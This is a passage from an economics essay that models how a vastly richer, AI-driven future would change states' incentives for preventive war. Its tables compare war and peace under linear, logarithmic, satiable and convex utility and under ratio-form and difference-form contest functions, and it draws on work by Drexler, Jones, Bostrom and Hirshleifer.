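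Most wars seem to do both kinds of damage. Suppose a war destroys 20 units at once and another 10% of everything for good. For the state that expects half the total in peace, war is then worth 0.58 × (0.9V − 20), which exceeds 0.5V only when V is above 527, compared with 145 if there is no permanent loss. If the permanent loss is more than about 13.8%, war is worth less than peace at any V. The 12% and 15% in these studies fall on either side of that threshold. But they measure one country's income or consumption, while d is a fraction of everything that two rivals could divide, so they can't show whether the permanent loss from a real war would be above or below the threshold.

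#### Nuclear war

None of this evidence comes from a large nuclear war between two armed sides, so it doesn't settle whether the survivors would recover. If they would, then even the loss of most of what exists today is a fixed loss, and a valuable enough future outweighs it. This result is uncomfortable because it means that believing in humanity's ability to recover can make a terrible war look worthwhile.

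If the war might kill everyone, the expected loss grows with V again. Suppose it has a 5% chance of killing everyone and otherwise destroys 20 units. For the state that expects half the total in peace, war is worth 0.95 × 0.58 × (V − 20), which is better than peace only if V is above 216. If the chance of extinction is more than 13.8%, war is worse than peace for that state however large V is. A state that expects only 40% in peace would accept a risk of up to 31% if V were large enough. These figures count extinction only as the loss of V. A leader who also puts a fixed value on survival itself would accept less risk, at least while V is small.

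Peace may carry a risk of extinction too. If that risk is 5%, the state that expects half the total in peace would accept an extinction risk of up to about 18% from war when V is very large.

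## Does diminishing marginal utility make a richer future more peaceful?

The calculations so far count every unit of value equally, so going from 40,000 to 40,100 matters as much as going from nothing to 100. But most people would value another $100 more if they had nothing than if they had $40,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility is a number that stands for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. If the same is true of states, abundance might remove the reason to fight, since even the smaller share would cover most of what anyone wants.

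### A thousandfold expansion

Eric Drexler made this argument in a 2018 talk and a later article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He thinks AI could increase world output roughly a thousandfold within a period that today's decision-makers care about. To show how this would affect rivalry, he measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same.

Suppose two parties each hold 0.5 units today. The table shows how much one of them would hold at each share of the enlarged total, with the change in log utility from today in brackets.

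| Share of the new total | Total grows by 50% | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.35 (+0.99) | 900 (+7.50) |
| 50% | 0.75 (+0.41) | 500 (+6.91) |
| 10% | 0.15 (−1.20) | 100 (+5.30) |

If a party's share of total wealth falls from half to a tenth, 50% growth leaves it much poorer than when it started, but thousandfold growth leaves it 200 times richer. Drexler concludes that when growth is this large, getting a reasonable share matters far more than getting a bigger one. Trying to take everything would provoke a conflict for a small improvement, so he thinks the risk would make the attempt worse than not trying.

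But moving from a 50% share to a 90% share adds 0.59 in both columns. The gain looks small on the right only because an equal share there already gives 6.91. Replacing 50% growth with thousandfold growth adds 6.50 to every row, including the bottom one, so it gives a party no new reason to choose one row over another.

### Scaling a curved utility function

The same thing happens in the running example, where the declining state chooses between a certain 40% of the total and a gamble on 72% or 8%. With log utility:

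| | V = 100 | V = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| War: 0.6 × ln(0.72V) + 0.4 × ln(0.08V) | 3.40 | 10.31 |
| Peace: ln(0.4V) | 3.69 | 10.60 |

Peace is ahead by 0.29 in both columns, because multiplying V by 1,000 adds ln 1,000 to the utility of every outcome. With linear utility, war was ahead at every V. Log utility therefore makes this state peaceful, and equally so in a poor world and a rich one.

Economists often use a wider family, called power utility, in which

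u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

and γ measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Linear utility has γ = 0, square-root utility has γ = 0.5, and the logarithm fills the gap at γ = 1. Multiplying wealth by k multiplies every utility by k^(1−γ), which again leaves the order of the options alone. With square roots, war is worth 6.22 and peace 6.32 when V is 100. When V is 10,000, they are worth 62.2 and 63.2.

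What γ does change is the share that the state would accept instead of fighting:

| γ | Certain share worth as much as war | Choice if peace brings 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 46.4% | war |
| 0.5 (square root) | 38.7% | peace |
| 1 (logarithm) | 29.9% | peace |
| 2 | 17.1% | peace |

The state switches from war to peace at a γ of about 0.42. Each row holds whatever V is.

Even the peaceful rows depend on the declining state getting 40%. A rival that concedes no more than it must can offer less to a state that dislikes risk. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3, war will then be worth the same to it as a certain 15.5% of the total with log utility, compared with 27.2% with linear utility. If it expects to get only 15.5% from then on, it fights now, because fighting now is worth 29.9%. Diminishing marginal utility therefore doesn't remove the commitment problem,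 because it lowers both the value of war today and the share the rival must offer later.

### Judging from today's position

Drexler concedes the point about equal differences in a footnote to his article. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and is offered either a doubling to $200,000 or, after a windfall, a choice between $100 million and $200 million. Both doublings have the same value under log utility, but he says most people would care far more about the first. He infers that an outcome's value depends on the position from which someone views it, and adds that his argument requires decision-makers to face what is in effect a single decision about one very large expansion.

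People may well feel this way, but that doesn't mean they would turn down a gamble. For someone with γ = 2, doubling their wealth from $100 million is worth a thousandth as much as doubling it from $100,000, which fits the footnote's intuition without any reference to a starting position. They would still make the same choice between war and peace at every V, because as V grows, the utility lost in defeat shrinks by the same factor as the utility gained in victory.

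The intuition that wealth makes people more peaceful probably comes from comparing money with effort. A person might give up evenings and weekends to get from $100,000 to $200,000, but few would do so to get from $100 million to $200 million, because the extra money would matter less to them and the lost time would matter just as much. *The Power of Money* (Schroyen and Treich, 2016) analyzes how wealth affects contests. Richer contestants try less hard when the prize is money and the effort isn't. They spend more when the effort costs money and the prize is something like prestige or ideological victory, because they miss the money less. Greater wealth might therefore reduce fighting over plunder but intensify fighting over ideology.

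Judging from today's position also assumes that nobody will reassess later. After the expansion, a rival with $100 million would find the chance to reach $200 million as tempting as any earlier doubling would have been. The commitment problem comes from this kind of later choice.

Drexler's argument does work when a grab for more could cost the expansion itself. Suppose a party can settle for half or try for 90%, and the attempt might provoke a conflict that stops all growth and leaves both sides with what they have today. With log utility and 50% growth ahead, the party would accept up to a 59% risk of that conflict. With thousandfold growth it would accept only 7.8%, and with millionfold growth 4.1%. The size of the future matters here because today's holdings stay fixed while the other outcomes grow. If the conflict instead destroys a fifth of the enlarged total, the loss grows in proportion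 to everything else, and V again has no effect on the risk the party would accept.

### Wealth that the war cannot reach

Something similar happens if each side owns wealth that the war would neither destroy nor transfer. A state is roughly in this position if it is fighting over a distant territory and a nuclear deterrent protects its homeland. Suppose the declining state has 100 units of safe wealth plus whatever it gets from V, and has log utility over the total.

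| Contested value V | Wealth after victory | Wealth after defeat | Wealth in peace | Certain wealth worth as much as war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107.2 | 100.8 | 104 | 104.6 | war |
| 100 | 172 | 108 | 140 | 142.8 | war |
| 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 500 | 447.1 | peace |

The state switches from war to peace when V passes about 237. When V is 10, even defeat leaves it with more than 100. Over such a narrow range of outcomes, a curved utility function is almost linear, and linear utility favours war. When V is 1,000, defeat would leave the state with little more than a third of what it could have had in peace.

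This is the clearest case in which a richer future makes a state more peaceful because of diminishing marginal utility. With power utility, raising V while safe wealth stays the same can only push the state toward peace, because the gamble becomes larger relative to what the state can fall back on. A state that prefers peace at a low V will therefore not prefer war at a higher one.

But the choice depends only on the ratio of V to safe wealth. If both grow a thousandfold, as they would in a general boom, the choice stays the same. If safe wealth grows faster than V, the state becomes more willing to fight. At V = 1,000, it keeps the peace with 100 units of safe wealth but goes to war with 1,000, because losing would then hurt it less.

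Schroyen and Treich find a similar ambiguity in how much contestants spend on winning a prize of fixed size. In the standard model, where utility is linear, outside wealth has no effect. With diminishing marginal utility, wealth makes spending less painful and winning less attractive. These two effects cancel if people's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are. Under a further condition on the utility function, the effect on spending is larger than the effect on winning, so the rich tend to spend more. They conclude that no general rule links wealth with conflict.

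### The value of staying alive

A war can also kill the people who start it, and being dead doesn't scale with anything. Set the utility of death at 0 and let the utility of wealth be its logarithm. A person with wealth V will accept a risk q of death in return for doubling it as long as

(1 − q) × ln(2V) > ln(V)

which means q can be as high as ln 2 / ln(2V). At V = 100 this is 13%, and at V = 100,000 it is 5.7%. A declining state would face much the same choice if it were certain of winning a war that would raise its share from 40% to 80%, at some risk of killing everyone.

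With square-root utility, the limit is 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, at any V. This differs from the result with logarithmic utility because death is given a utility of 0, which corresponds to a different level of wealth in each function. The square root is 0 when wealth is 0, so death is as bad as having nothing, which is the same at every scale. The logarithm is 0 when wealth is 1, so death is as bad as living on a single unit, which becomes a smaller fraction of V as V grows.

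Economists use data to estimate how bad death is compared with poverty, because the mathematics alone doesn't determine it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from how much Americans value avoiding small risks to their lives, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Jones adds a constant to the utility function so that this ratio is 6 at today's living standards.

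Using his method, the next table gives the highest risk of death that a person would accept for a doubling of consumption.

| Utility of consuming c times today's level | Today | 10 times richer | 1,000 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 5 + c | 14% | 40% | 50% |
| Square root: 4 + 2√c | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Logarithm: 6 + ln c | 10% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| γ = 2: 7 − 1/c | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.007% |

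Wealth makes people more careful with their lives if γ is above 5/6, and less careful if it is below that. When γ is low, the utility from consumption eventually far exceeds the constant that represents being alive. When γ is 2, utility can never exceed 7, and someone ten times richer than today's average American already has 6.9. More wealth could add at most 0.1 to that person's utility, while death would take away all 6.9.

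#### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones built his model to work out how much risk of extinction humanity should accept in return for faster growth from AI. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so it is worth continuing for another year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times as much.

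With log utility, the ratio reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected harm exceeds the benefit from the first day, so it is best never to start, even with log utility.

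In his second model, the risk of extinction comes once, at the start, and growth without AI would be 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is barely better than 10% growth, because the ceiling on utility is close. Jones (2025) illustrates this in a set of slides by remarking that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, which is one reason he concentrates on higher values of γ.

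*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also prefers a γ above 1, but warns that economists estimate it from how individuals trade consumption today against consumption tomorrow, so it may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept. Jones points out a related weakness in his own model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

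The right-hand column shows an exception. Longer life and the risk of death can both be measured in years of life, so gains in life expectancy don't lose their value as people get richer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that people alive today should often accept a high probability of catastrophe, even if additional years of good life have diminishing value to them.

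This exception gives a declining state a reason to fight only if the winner would keep the cures to itself. If the loser could buy them too, they would make being alive more valuable after either war or peace, so risking death in a war would be more foolish.

Population drops out of Jones's first model because every person shares in both the gain and the risk. The reason a future is more valuable therefore matters. If each person consumes more, diminishing marginal utility applies. If more people live equally well, each person's utility stays the same and total utility grows in proportion to population, which doesn't change the choice.

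#### When peace is the dangerous option

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that growth can make the world safer in the long run partly because a richer planner will pay more for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is already worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. The effect of growth depends on marginal utility falling as consumption rises. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives each unit of AI services the same weight at every date, so in that model growth doesn't raise the value of safety in this way.

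A richer world would not necessarily spend more to avoid war. Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from AI, explains why in a comment that another user quotes below a forum post by leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which summarises an early draft of the same work. The draft treats the whole world as a single decision-maker that trades consumption against danger. Such a decision-maker would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, since it has nobody to fight. In the real world, even a rich state may spend heavily on war because it fears being conquered.

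A declining state may think that peace is more dangerous to its survival than war. Suppose that in peace it faces a 10% chance that its rival will destroy it later on. If it attacks now, the chance of destruction is 5%, but the war will halve its consumption for good. Using Jones's utility function with γ = 2:

| | At today's living standards | 10 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.9 × 6 = 5.40 | 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.21 |
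| War | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 | 0.95 × 6.8 = 6.46 |
| Choice | peace | war |

The state switches to war once it is nearly three times as rich as today. As it grows richer, losing half its consumption hurts less, while the extra five percentage points in its chance of survival from war are worth more. Wealth strengthens the desire to stay alive, which favours whichever option looks safer. This supports peace only as long as leaders believe that their rival will let them live.

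### Wants that run out

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2018) calls values "resource-satiable" if a modest amount of resources nearly fulfils them. It calculates that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would give every person $40,000 a year. A rich enough state could give everyone on earth an excellent life with 0.1% of its GDP. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything at all.

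Suppose the declining state wants 100 units and has no use for more.

| V | Satisfied wants if it fights | Satisfied wants in peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.4 | 40 | war |
| 200 | 66.4 | 80 | peace |
| 1,000 | 92 | 100 | peace |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | no reason to fight |

Above V = 250, a 40% share gives the state everything it wants, so it can only lose by fighting. Above 1,250, it would have enough even after a defeat. It then has no reason to fear its rival's growth either, provided the rival leaves it enough, such as 5% of 2,000. Satiable wants therefore weaken the commitment problem itself, which log utility didn't do, because a rival can break its promises and still leave the declining state satisfied.

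This requires the rival to leave something. A victor or a rising state that took everything would leave the other side with nothing, however large V is. Bostrom and colleagues therefore care more about making sure that powerful actors are at least slightly generous than about how generous they are.

Satiable wants also make people indifferent to loss. In the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a commenter notes that if you don't care much about enormously wonderful futures, you won't give up much to avoid losing them. Someone who has no use for more than 100 units sees little difference between a war that destroys a tenth of an enormous future and one that destroys nine-tenths of it. That person has no reason to start the war and little reason to prevent someone else from starting it.

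### Whose preferences decide?

Citizens probably have sharply diminishing utility, and Bostrom and colleagues think this is true of power as well as wealth. They say most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. The two would be equally good if utility were linear.

Citizens don't usually choose between war and peace, though. Shulman points out that politicians worry more about their careers and terms of office than about national outcomes, and that each voter bears only a tiny part of the consequences. A head of state usually already has everything they personally want that money can buy. More national wealth won't change how they live, so other motives matter more, such as staying in office, status, and power over others. People who rise to the top of a state may also value power differently from the typical person Bostrom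 and colleagues have in mind.

Other decision-makers might keep valuing extra resources however many they have. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives several reasons to expect this after a large expansion. As people get richer, they will satisfy their limited wants and eventually spend most of their resources on any want that has no limit. People with linear values, who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, will also accept riskier deals with higher average returns, such as giving up secure resources near Earth for uncertain ones far away. Over time, they would end up owning most resources.

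Forethought's model shows what this does to the choice between war and peace. A person gets a utility of √x from spending x dollars on necessities and luxuries. Every dollar spent on a good without limit, such as simulated copies of themselves or societies that live by their culture, adds 0.025. The sensible plan is to spend the first $400 on necessities and luxuries and everything after that on the unlimited good. Applying the fractions of the running example to this person's wealth gives:

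| V | War | Peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 13.9 | 14.1 | peace |
| $1,000 | 20.4 | 20.0 | war |
| $10,000 | 126 | 110 | war |

The change comes at about $830. At low V the person behaves like someone with square-root utility and avoids the gamble, but at high V their ordinary wants are already met and they behave like someone with linear utility. Having both kinds of want therefore makes a richer future less peaceful, whereas satiable wants alone made it more peaceful. Even a weak taste for something unlimited has this effect if V is large enough.

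Forethought adds two more theoretical arguments for linear values. The first is that if the value of doing good today shouldn't depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past, then under some standard assumptions, the value of a population whose members are equally well off must be proportional to its size. The second extends the safe-wealth argument to the whole universe. If the universe contains far more value than anyone can affect, any one contest changes the total very little, and any smooth utility function is nearly linear over a small range.

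These arguments work better as predictions about the distant future than as descriptions of how a leader decides now. The argument about who ends up owning most resources assumes a long period of trade in a settled world, but leaders decide whether to start a preventive war before anyone knows whether such a world will exist. The argument from the size of the universe works only for people who care about value wherever it occurs. It doesn't apply to a government that cares only about its own citizens, because that government doesn't see its share as a small addition to a vast total.

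Forethought itself is very unsure what people will want after such an expansion. One reason is that people rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others. They seem to devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of good, whatever its price. This is evidence against the model above, in which the unlimited good takes over the budget. But it doesn't show how people would feel about gambling with the total. Someone who always spends half on themselves and half on others could value each doubling of their wealth equally, or each extra dollar equally.

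Linear values don't have to lead to war either, because rivals may care about some of the same things. Suppose the declining state values the rival's use of resources at a fraction h of its own use of them. In the running example, peace is then worth (0.4 + 0.6h)V to the declining state. War is worth (0.464 + 0.336h)V, because the rival will on average hold 33.6% of the original total after the fighting. Peace is therefore better at any V if the declining state values the rival's use of resources more than about a quarter as much as its own (h above about 0.24).

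## When does the winner's advantage grow faster than the total?

With diminishing marginal utility, having everything is worth less than twice as much as having half. For some prizes, it may be worth more than twice as much. For example, a state that rules a whole island has no land border to defend, while two states that share it have to guard against each other. Economists call a value convex if each additional unit adds more than the one before. How a more valuable future affects the case for war over a convex prize depends on whether the value is convex in the share that one side holds or in the total that the two sides could divide.

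### The share and the total

Take the state that expects half of the total in peace. With linear values it doesn't attack, because war is worth only 0.464V to it. Now let each side value its holdings at V times the square of its share, so that half is worth 0.25V and everything is worth V. Victory leaves the state with 72% of the original total and defeat leaves it with 8%, so

War = (0.6 × 0.72² + 0.4 × 0.08²) × V = 0.31V

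Peace = 0.5² × V = 0.25V

The state now attacks whether V is 100 or 100,000. Convexity in the share makes war more attractive, but no more so when V is large than when it is small.

V matters only if the worth of victory grows faster than the worth of peace. Suppose values are linear again, but the worth of victory is also multiplied by (V/100)^0.1. This bonus is mild, since the multiplier grows by only 26% each time V rises tenfold.

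| V | War | Peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.4 | 50 | peace |
| 1,000 | 576 | 500 | war |
| 10,000 | 7,167 | 5,000 | war |

The state switches when V reaches about 223 if the exponent is 0.1, or about 300,000 if the exponent is 0.01.

The bonus has to apply only to victory. If every holding x is worth x^1.1, including what the state has in peace and what it keeps after a defeat, then V^1.1 multiplies the value of every outcome and cancels when war and peace are compared. War is worth 0.443 V^1.1 and peace is worth 0.467 V^1.1, so the state stays at peace forever. Anyone who argues for war because large holdings are disproportionately valuable therefore has to explain why the winner of a war gets that benefit and a peaceful state in a much richer world doesn't.

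### Where a winner's bonus could come from

#### Things that only one side can have

Suppose a fifth of the total value V lies in a holy city that benefits neither side while both claim it. In peace the state gets half of the other 80%, or 0.4V. War is still worth 0.464V, because the victor takes the city and most of the rest. The state attacks, although it would have kept the peace if the two sides could have shared the city. This reason for war is equally strong at any V.

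If the city is worth a fixed 20 units, peace brings 0.5 × (V − 20), which is less than the 0.464V expected from war only when V is below 278. Such a city therefore causes wars between poor rivals but not rich ones. It would become a stronger reason for war as V grows only if its value grew faster than everything else's, as might be true of a strait that carries a rising share of the world's trade. Even then, the effect would be limited because the strait can't be worth more than the total.

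#### Projects that need a minimum size

Increasing returns often come from a threshold, such as the cost of a space programme or a very large laboratory. For example, suppose only a state with at least 360 units can run a project, which adds 50 to what the state has. The victor can run it once V reaches 500, while a state with half the total in peace can't run it until V reaches 720.

Between those two values, war is worth 0.464V + 30, because the state has a 60% chance of winning and running the project. Peace is worth 0.5V, which is less throughout that range. Once the future is worth more than 720, the state can have the project without fighting, so it prefers peace again.

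Returns that increase without limit would also apply to the half that the state holds in peace, so V would cancel as it did with x^1.1. The victor gets a permanent bonus only if there is some benefit that half of any total, however large, cannot provide.

#### Status and power over others

Status depends on rank, and a rich world has no more top positions than a poor one. For a leader with linear values, a victory that brings a fixed amount of glory matters less as V grows, as it did for the ruler who valued a triumph at 3. The effect reverses if the marginal utility of wealth falls quickly enough. Suppose a state has power utility with γ = 2, so that its utility from wealth x is −1/x, and winning adds 0.01 to its utility.

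| V | War | Peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.052 | −0.020 | peace |
| 1,000 | +0.0002 | −0.0020 | war |

The state switches to attacking at a V of about 640. By then, extra wealth is worth almost nothing to it, so the risk of losing wealth no longer holds it back, while the value of glory hasn't changed. With log utility, the two effects balance, so at any V the state attacks if glory adds more than about 0.86 to its utility.

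Of these sources, status is the most likely to make a richer future more dangerous, because leaders have little use for more personal wealth. This can happen even if the prize itself is not convex, because the amount of wealth a leader would risk for the same glory grows faster than the total.

Power over others can be an end in itself, in which case it works like status, or a means to a bigger share later. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) model the second possibility in *A Theory of Power Wars*. Each side's share of military power is its chance of winning a war, and its share of political power is the fraction of resources it gets in peace under existing institutions. If neither side looks ahead, a side attacks when its military share exceeds its political share by more than the cost of war. With 60% of military power and 50% of political power, a state attacks if war costs less than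 10% of the resources at stake in that period.

Looking ahead can make the state more willing to fight. If a war now is sure to be decisive, the winner takes all the resources in both of the model's two periods. When both periods count equally, the state attacks if war costs less than about 19.5% of one period's resources, because it bears the cost once but keeps the winnings for both periods. But Herrera and colleagues set each period's resources to 1 and measure the cost of war against them. Future power is worth a fraction of future resources in this model, so multiplying both periods' resources and the cost of war by ten does not change the state's choice.

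#### Not having to arm any more

A victor that has eliminated its only rival can stop preparing to fight it, which could save a lot. Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that between 1960 and 2008 arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war did, because wars are rare while almost every state arms almost all the time. This doesn't mean that fighting would have been cheaper, since the wars of that period didn't end the need to arm and included no all-out war between nuclear powers.

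In the running example, the state that expects half of the total would attack if peace required spending more than 3.6% of V on arms and victory made that spending unnecessary. If arms spending rises in proportion to V, the size of V doesn't affect the decision. If arms cost a fixed 10 units, the state stops wanting war once V passes 278. The saving makes war more attractive as V grows only if arms take a rising fraction of V, and that fraction can't rise forever.

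A victor may also have to keep arming, against a conquered population or against some third state that the victory has frightened.

### Odds that depend on the size of the lead

So far the state has had a 60% chance of winning at every V. That fits the usual contest function, x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m), in which only the ratio of the two sides' spending matters. The economist Gordon Tullock used this ratio form to study competition for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference matters:

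p = 1 / (1 + exp[k(x2 − x1)])

Here k measures how much each unit of the lead counts. With m = 1 and k = 0.1, the two formulas agree when spending is small.

| Spending | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 12 against 10 | 55% | 55% |
| 36 against 30 | 55% | 65% |
| 120 against 100 | 55% | 88% |

A 20% lead is a lead of 2 units in the first row and 20 in the last. Under the difference form, the same proportional lead is therefore more decisive in a richer world, if both sides' military spending grows along with everything else. In the running example, the state that expects to get half of the total will attack if its chance of winning is above about 66%. It stays at peace when it spends 12 against the other side's 10, but attacks once both budgets are a little over three times larger.

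The expected shift in power can also grow. For example, the declining state might spend 12 throughout, while the rising state spends 10 today and 14 later.

| | Ratio form | Difference form | Difference form, all spending 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state's chance today (r1) | 45% | 45% | 12% |
| Rising state's chance later (r2) | 54% | 55% | 88% |
| Shift, in percentage points | 8 | 10 | 76 |

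Under Powell's condition, if war destroys 20% of the stake, a very patient declining state attacks when the shift is more than 25 points. The shift is far below 25 points in the first two columns and far above it in the third, although the rising state overtakes its rival by the same proportion in all three.

This result holds only if the rising state catches up. If its spending rises from 10 to 15 while its rival spends 20, its chance of winning rises by 11 percentage points under the difference form. Doubling all spending increases that shift to 15 points, but multiplying all spending by ten reduces it to less than 1 point, because the rival is still 50 units ahead after the rise and almost certain to win. Under this formula, a richer world makes overtaking more dangerous, but it also makes a secure lead safer.

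#### Which formula makes more sense?

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, point out that adding the same amount to both sides' military capacity does not change the odds under the difference form, just as multiplying both by the same number does not change them under the ratio form. With k = 0.1, a side with 12 against 10 has the same 55% chance of winning as a side with 112 against 110, which seems strange for two large armies of nearly equal size.

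But the ratio form also has odd results. A side that spends nothing is certain to lose, even if its enemy spends only a dollar. Hirshleifer thinks real losers often keep something, because finding and extracting all the spoils takes the victor effort. He suggests the ratio form for conditions like an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective. He thinks the difference form fits better where there are places to hide, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted.

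The value of k depends on the units. If we count spending in cents instead of dollars, k has to be a hundred times smaller to give the same odds. Real growth is different from a change of units because a richer world has more weapons. Still, k might fall as armies grow, since one more tank matters less among thousands than among ten. If k halved each time both sides' spending doubled, the odds would stay at 55%. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, also describe a family of difference-based formulas that can be scale invariant. For example, dividing the lead by the two sides' combined spending gives the same number for 12 against 10 as for 120 against 100.

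### How much do the two sides spend?

In those examples, both military budgets grew in proportion to the total. Under the ratio form, there is a good reason to expect this. The lecture notes *War Over an Internal Prize. Conditions for Peace* set out a one-period model by Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón (2010), in which two countries have combined resources b and fight over all of it. They spend u and v on the war, and the winner gets whatever remains. If m = 1 and neither can recover any of its spending, the first country expects

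(b − u − v) × u/(u + v) = b·u/(u + v) − u

One more unit of spending brings the country b·v/(u + v)² and costs it 1. The two countries face the same problem, so they spend the same amount. Setting u = v makes the gain b/(4u), which equals the cost of 1 when u = b/4.

Each side therefore spends a quarter of their joint resources. Two countries with 100 each spend 50 each, and the winner gets the remaining 100. Each can expect 50 from war, compared with 100 in peace, so neither wants to fight. Two countries with 100,000 each spend 50,000 each and also prefer peace. A different m changes the fraction (with m = 2 it is a third), but it still doesn't depend on b.

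The quarter applies as long as the poorer country owns at least that much. If it owns less, it spends everything it has, and it may want war. In the notes' version, the winner recovers part of both sides' spending. If a country with 200 faces one with 800 and the winner recovers half, the poorer country spends all 200 and the richer one spends about 432. The poorer country then has a 32% chance of winning and expects 216 from war, more than the 200 it has. With half the spending recovered, the poorer country gains from war whenever it owns less than about 22% of the combined resources, whether the total is 1,000 or 1,000,000.

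States often arm to bargain or deter, as the overview *Economics of Conflict* points out, so money spent on arms is lost to other uses even if no war follows.

Under the difference form, the size of the prize matters. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V and each pays for its own arms. Hirshleifer shows that neither side ever stays unarmed under the ratio form, because if both were unarmed, the smallest amount of spending would raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Under the difference form, the first unit of spending raises that chance by only k/4, for an expected gain of kV/4. If V is no more than 4/k, this gain doesn't exceed the cost, and both sides can remain unarmed.

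With k = 0.04, an unarmed truce holds only up to V = 100, where each side gets 50. If V rises to 200, the truce gives each side 100. But a side that spends 44 while its rival spends nothing wins 85% of the time and nets 127, so the truce breaks down. This is the clearest case in which a more valuable prize is by itself a reason for conflict.

A more valuable prize can also stop a weaker party from giving in. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends 66 and the second gives in, spending nothing, which leaves the second with a 7% chance of winning and an expected gain of 6.7. If both values were ten times larger and the second side still spent nothing, the first would spend 127. The second could then spend 217, win 97% of the time and expect to gain 757 after its spending, so it would no longer give in.

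However, the same calculations make the jump from 55% to 88% less plausible. Under the difference form, the lead a side wants over its rival grows much more slowly than the prize. In the last example, it rises from 66 to 127 when the prize grows from 400 to 4,000. Two governments that believed this formula would have no reason to raise their budgets from 12 and 10 to 120 and 100 just because the prize was ten times as large. They might do so for other reasons, such as a habit of spending a fixed percentage of GDP on defence.

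### What the battlefield evidence supports

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, tested the two formulas on 315 European battles of the seventeenth century, using the number of soldiers on each side as the measure of effort. Because each battle has one winner and one loser, he chose at random which side's point of view to record it from. He also built a formula that includes both forms, with an extra parameter that is 0 if only the difference in effort matters and approaches 1 if only the ratio does.

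Hwang estimates this parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. That is very close to the value for the ratio form and about five standard errors from the value for the difference form. The ratio form also fits the data clearly better overall, although neither form predicts winners very well. The ratio form is right in 67.6% of battles and the difference form in 65.4%. Hwang calls his conclusion tentative.

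His estimate of k suggests how much scale would matter if the difference form were right after all. If we ignore his adjustments for particular armies and wars, 12,000 soldiers would have a 51% chance of beating 10,000, and 120,000 would have a 60% chance of beating 100,000. The odds improve with scale, but far less than a rise from 55% to 88%.

There are few other tests. The main data on the Second World War record only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so nobody can use them to test the difference form. Jia and Skaperdas note that commanders commit more or fewer troops depending on how they expect a battle to go, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. They add that morale and intelligence are hard to measure and that military technology changes. Researchers in other fields have struggled to tell such formulas apart even with good data.

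Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained important throughout. But according to the summary in Jia and Skaperdas, raising the attacker's force ratio by one unit adds about 5 percentage points to its chance of success, while better leadership adds about 45. Rotte and Schmidt build the force ratio into their model, so their results can't show whether it is the right measure.

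Troop numbers in a single battle are also a poor measure of what two economies can put into a war lasting years, and variation among seventeenth-century armies is weak evidence about a world many times richer.

The ratio form doesn't guarantee stable odds over time, since m can change. Hwang estimates m at 0.70 for the seventeenth century and 3.42 for 188 battles of the Second World War. A side that spends 12 against its rival's 10 wins 53% of the time with the first value and 65% with the second. If the rival is the rising state and increases its spending from 10 to 14, its chances improve by 6 points in the first case and 28 in the second. The 28-point gain is enough to set off a preventive war when war destroys 20% of the stake. The two estimates use different measures of strength, which may explain part of the gap between them. But if the technology that makes the future richer also raises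 m, the declining state may attack even though multiplying V alone would never have made it do so.

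## What if the future becomes more valuable and the present does not?

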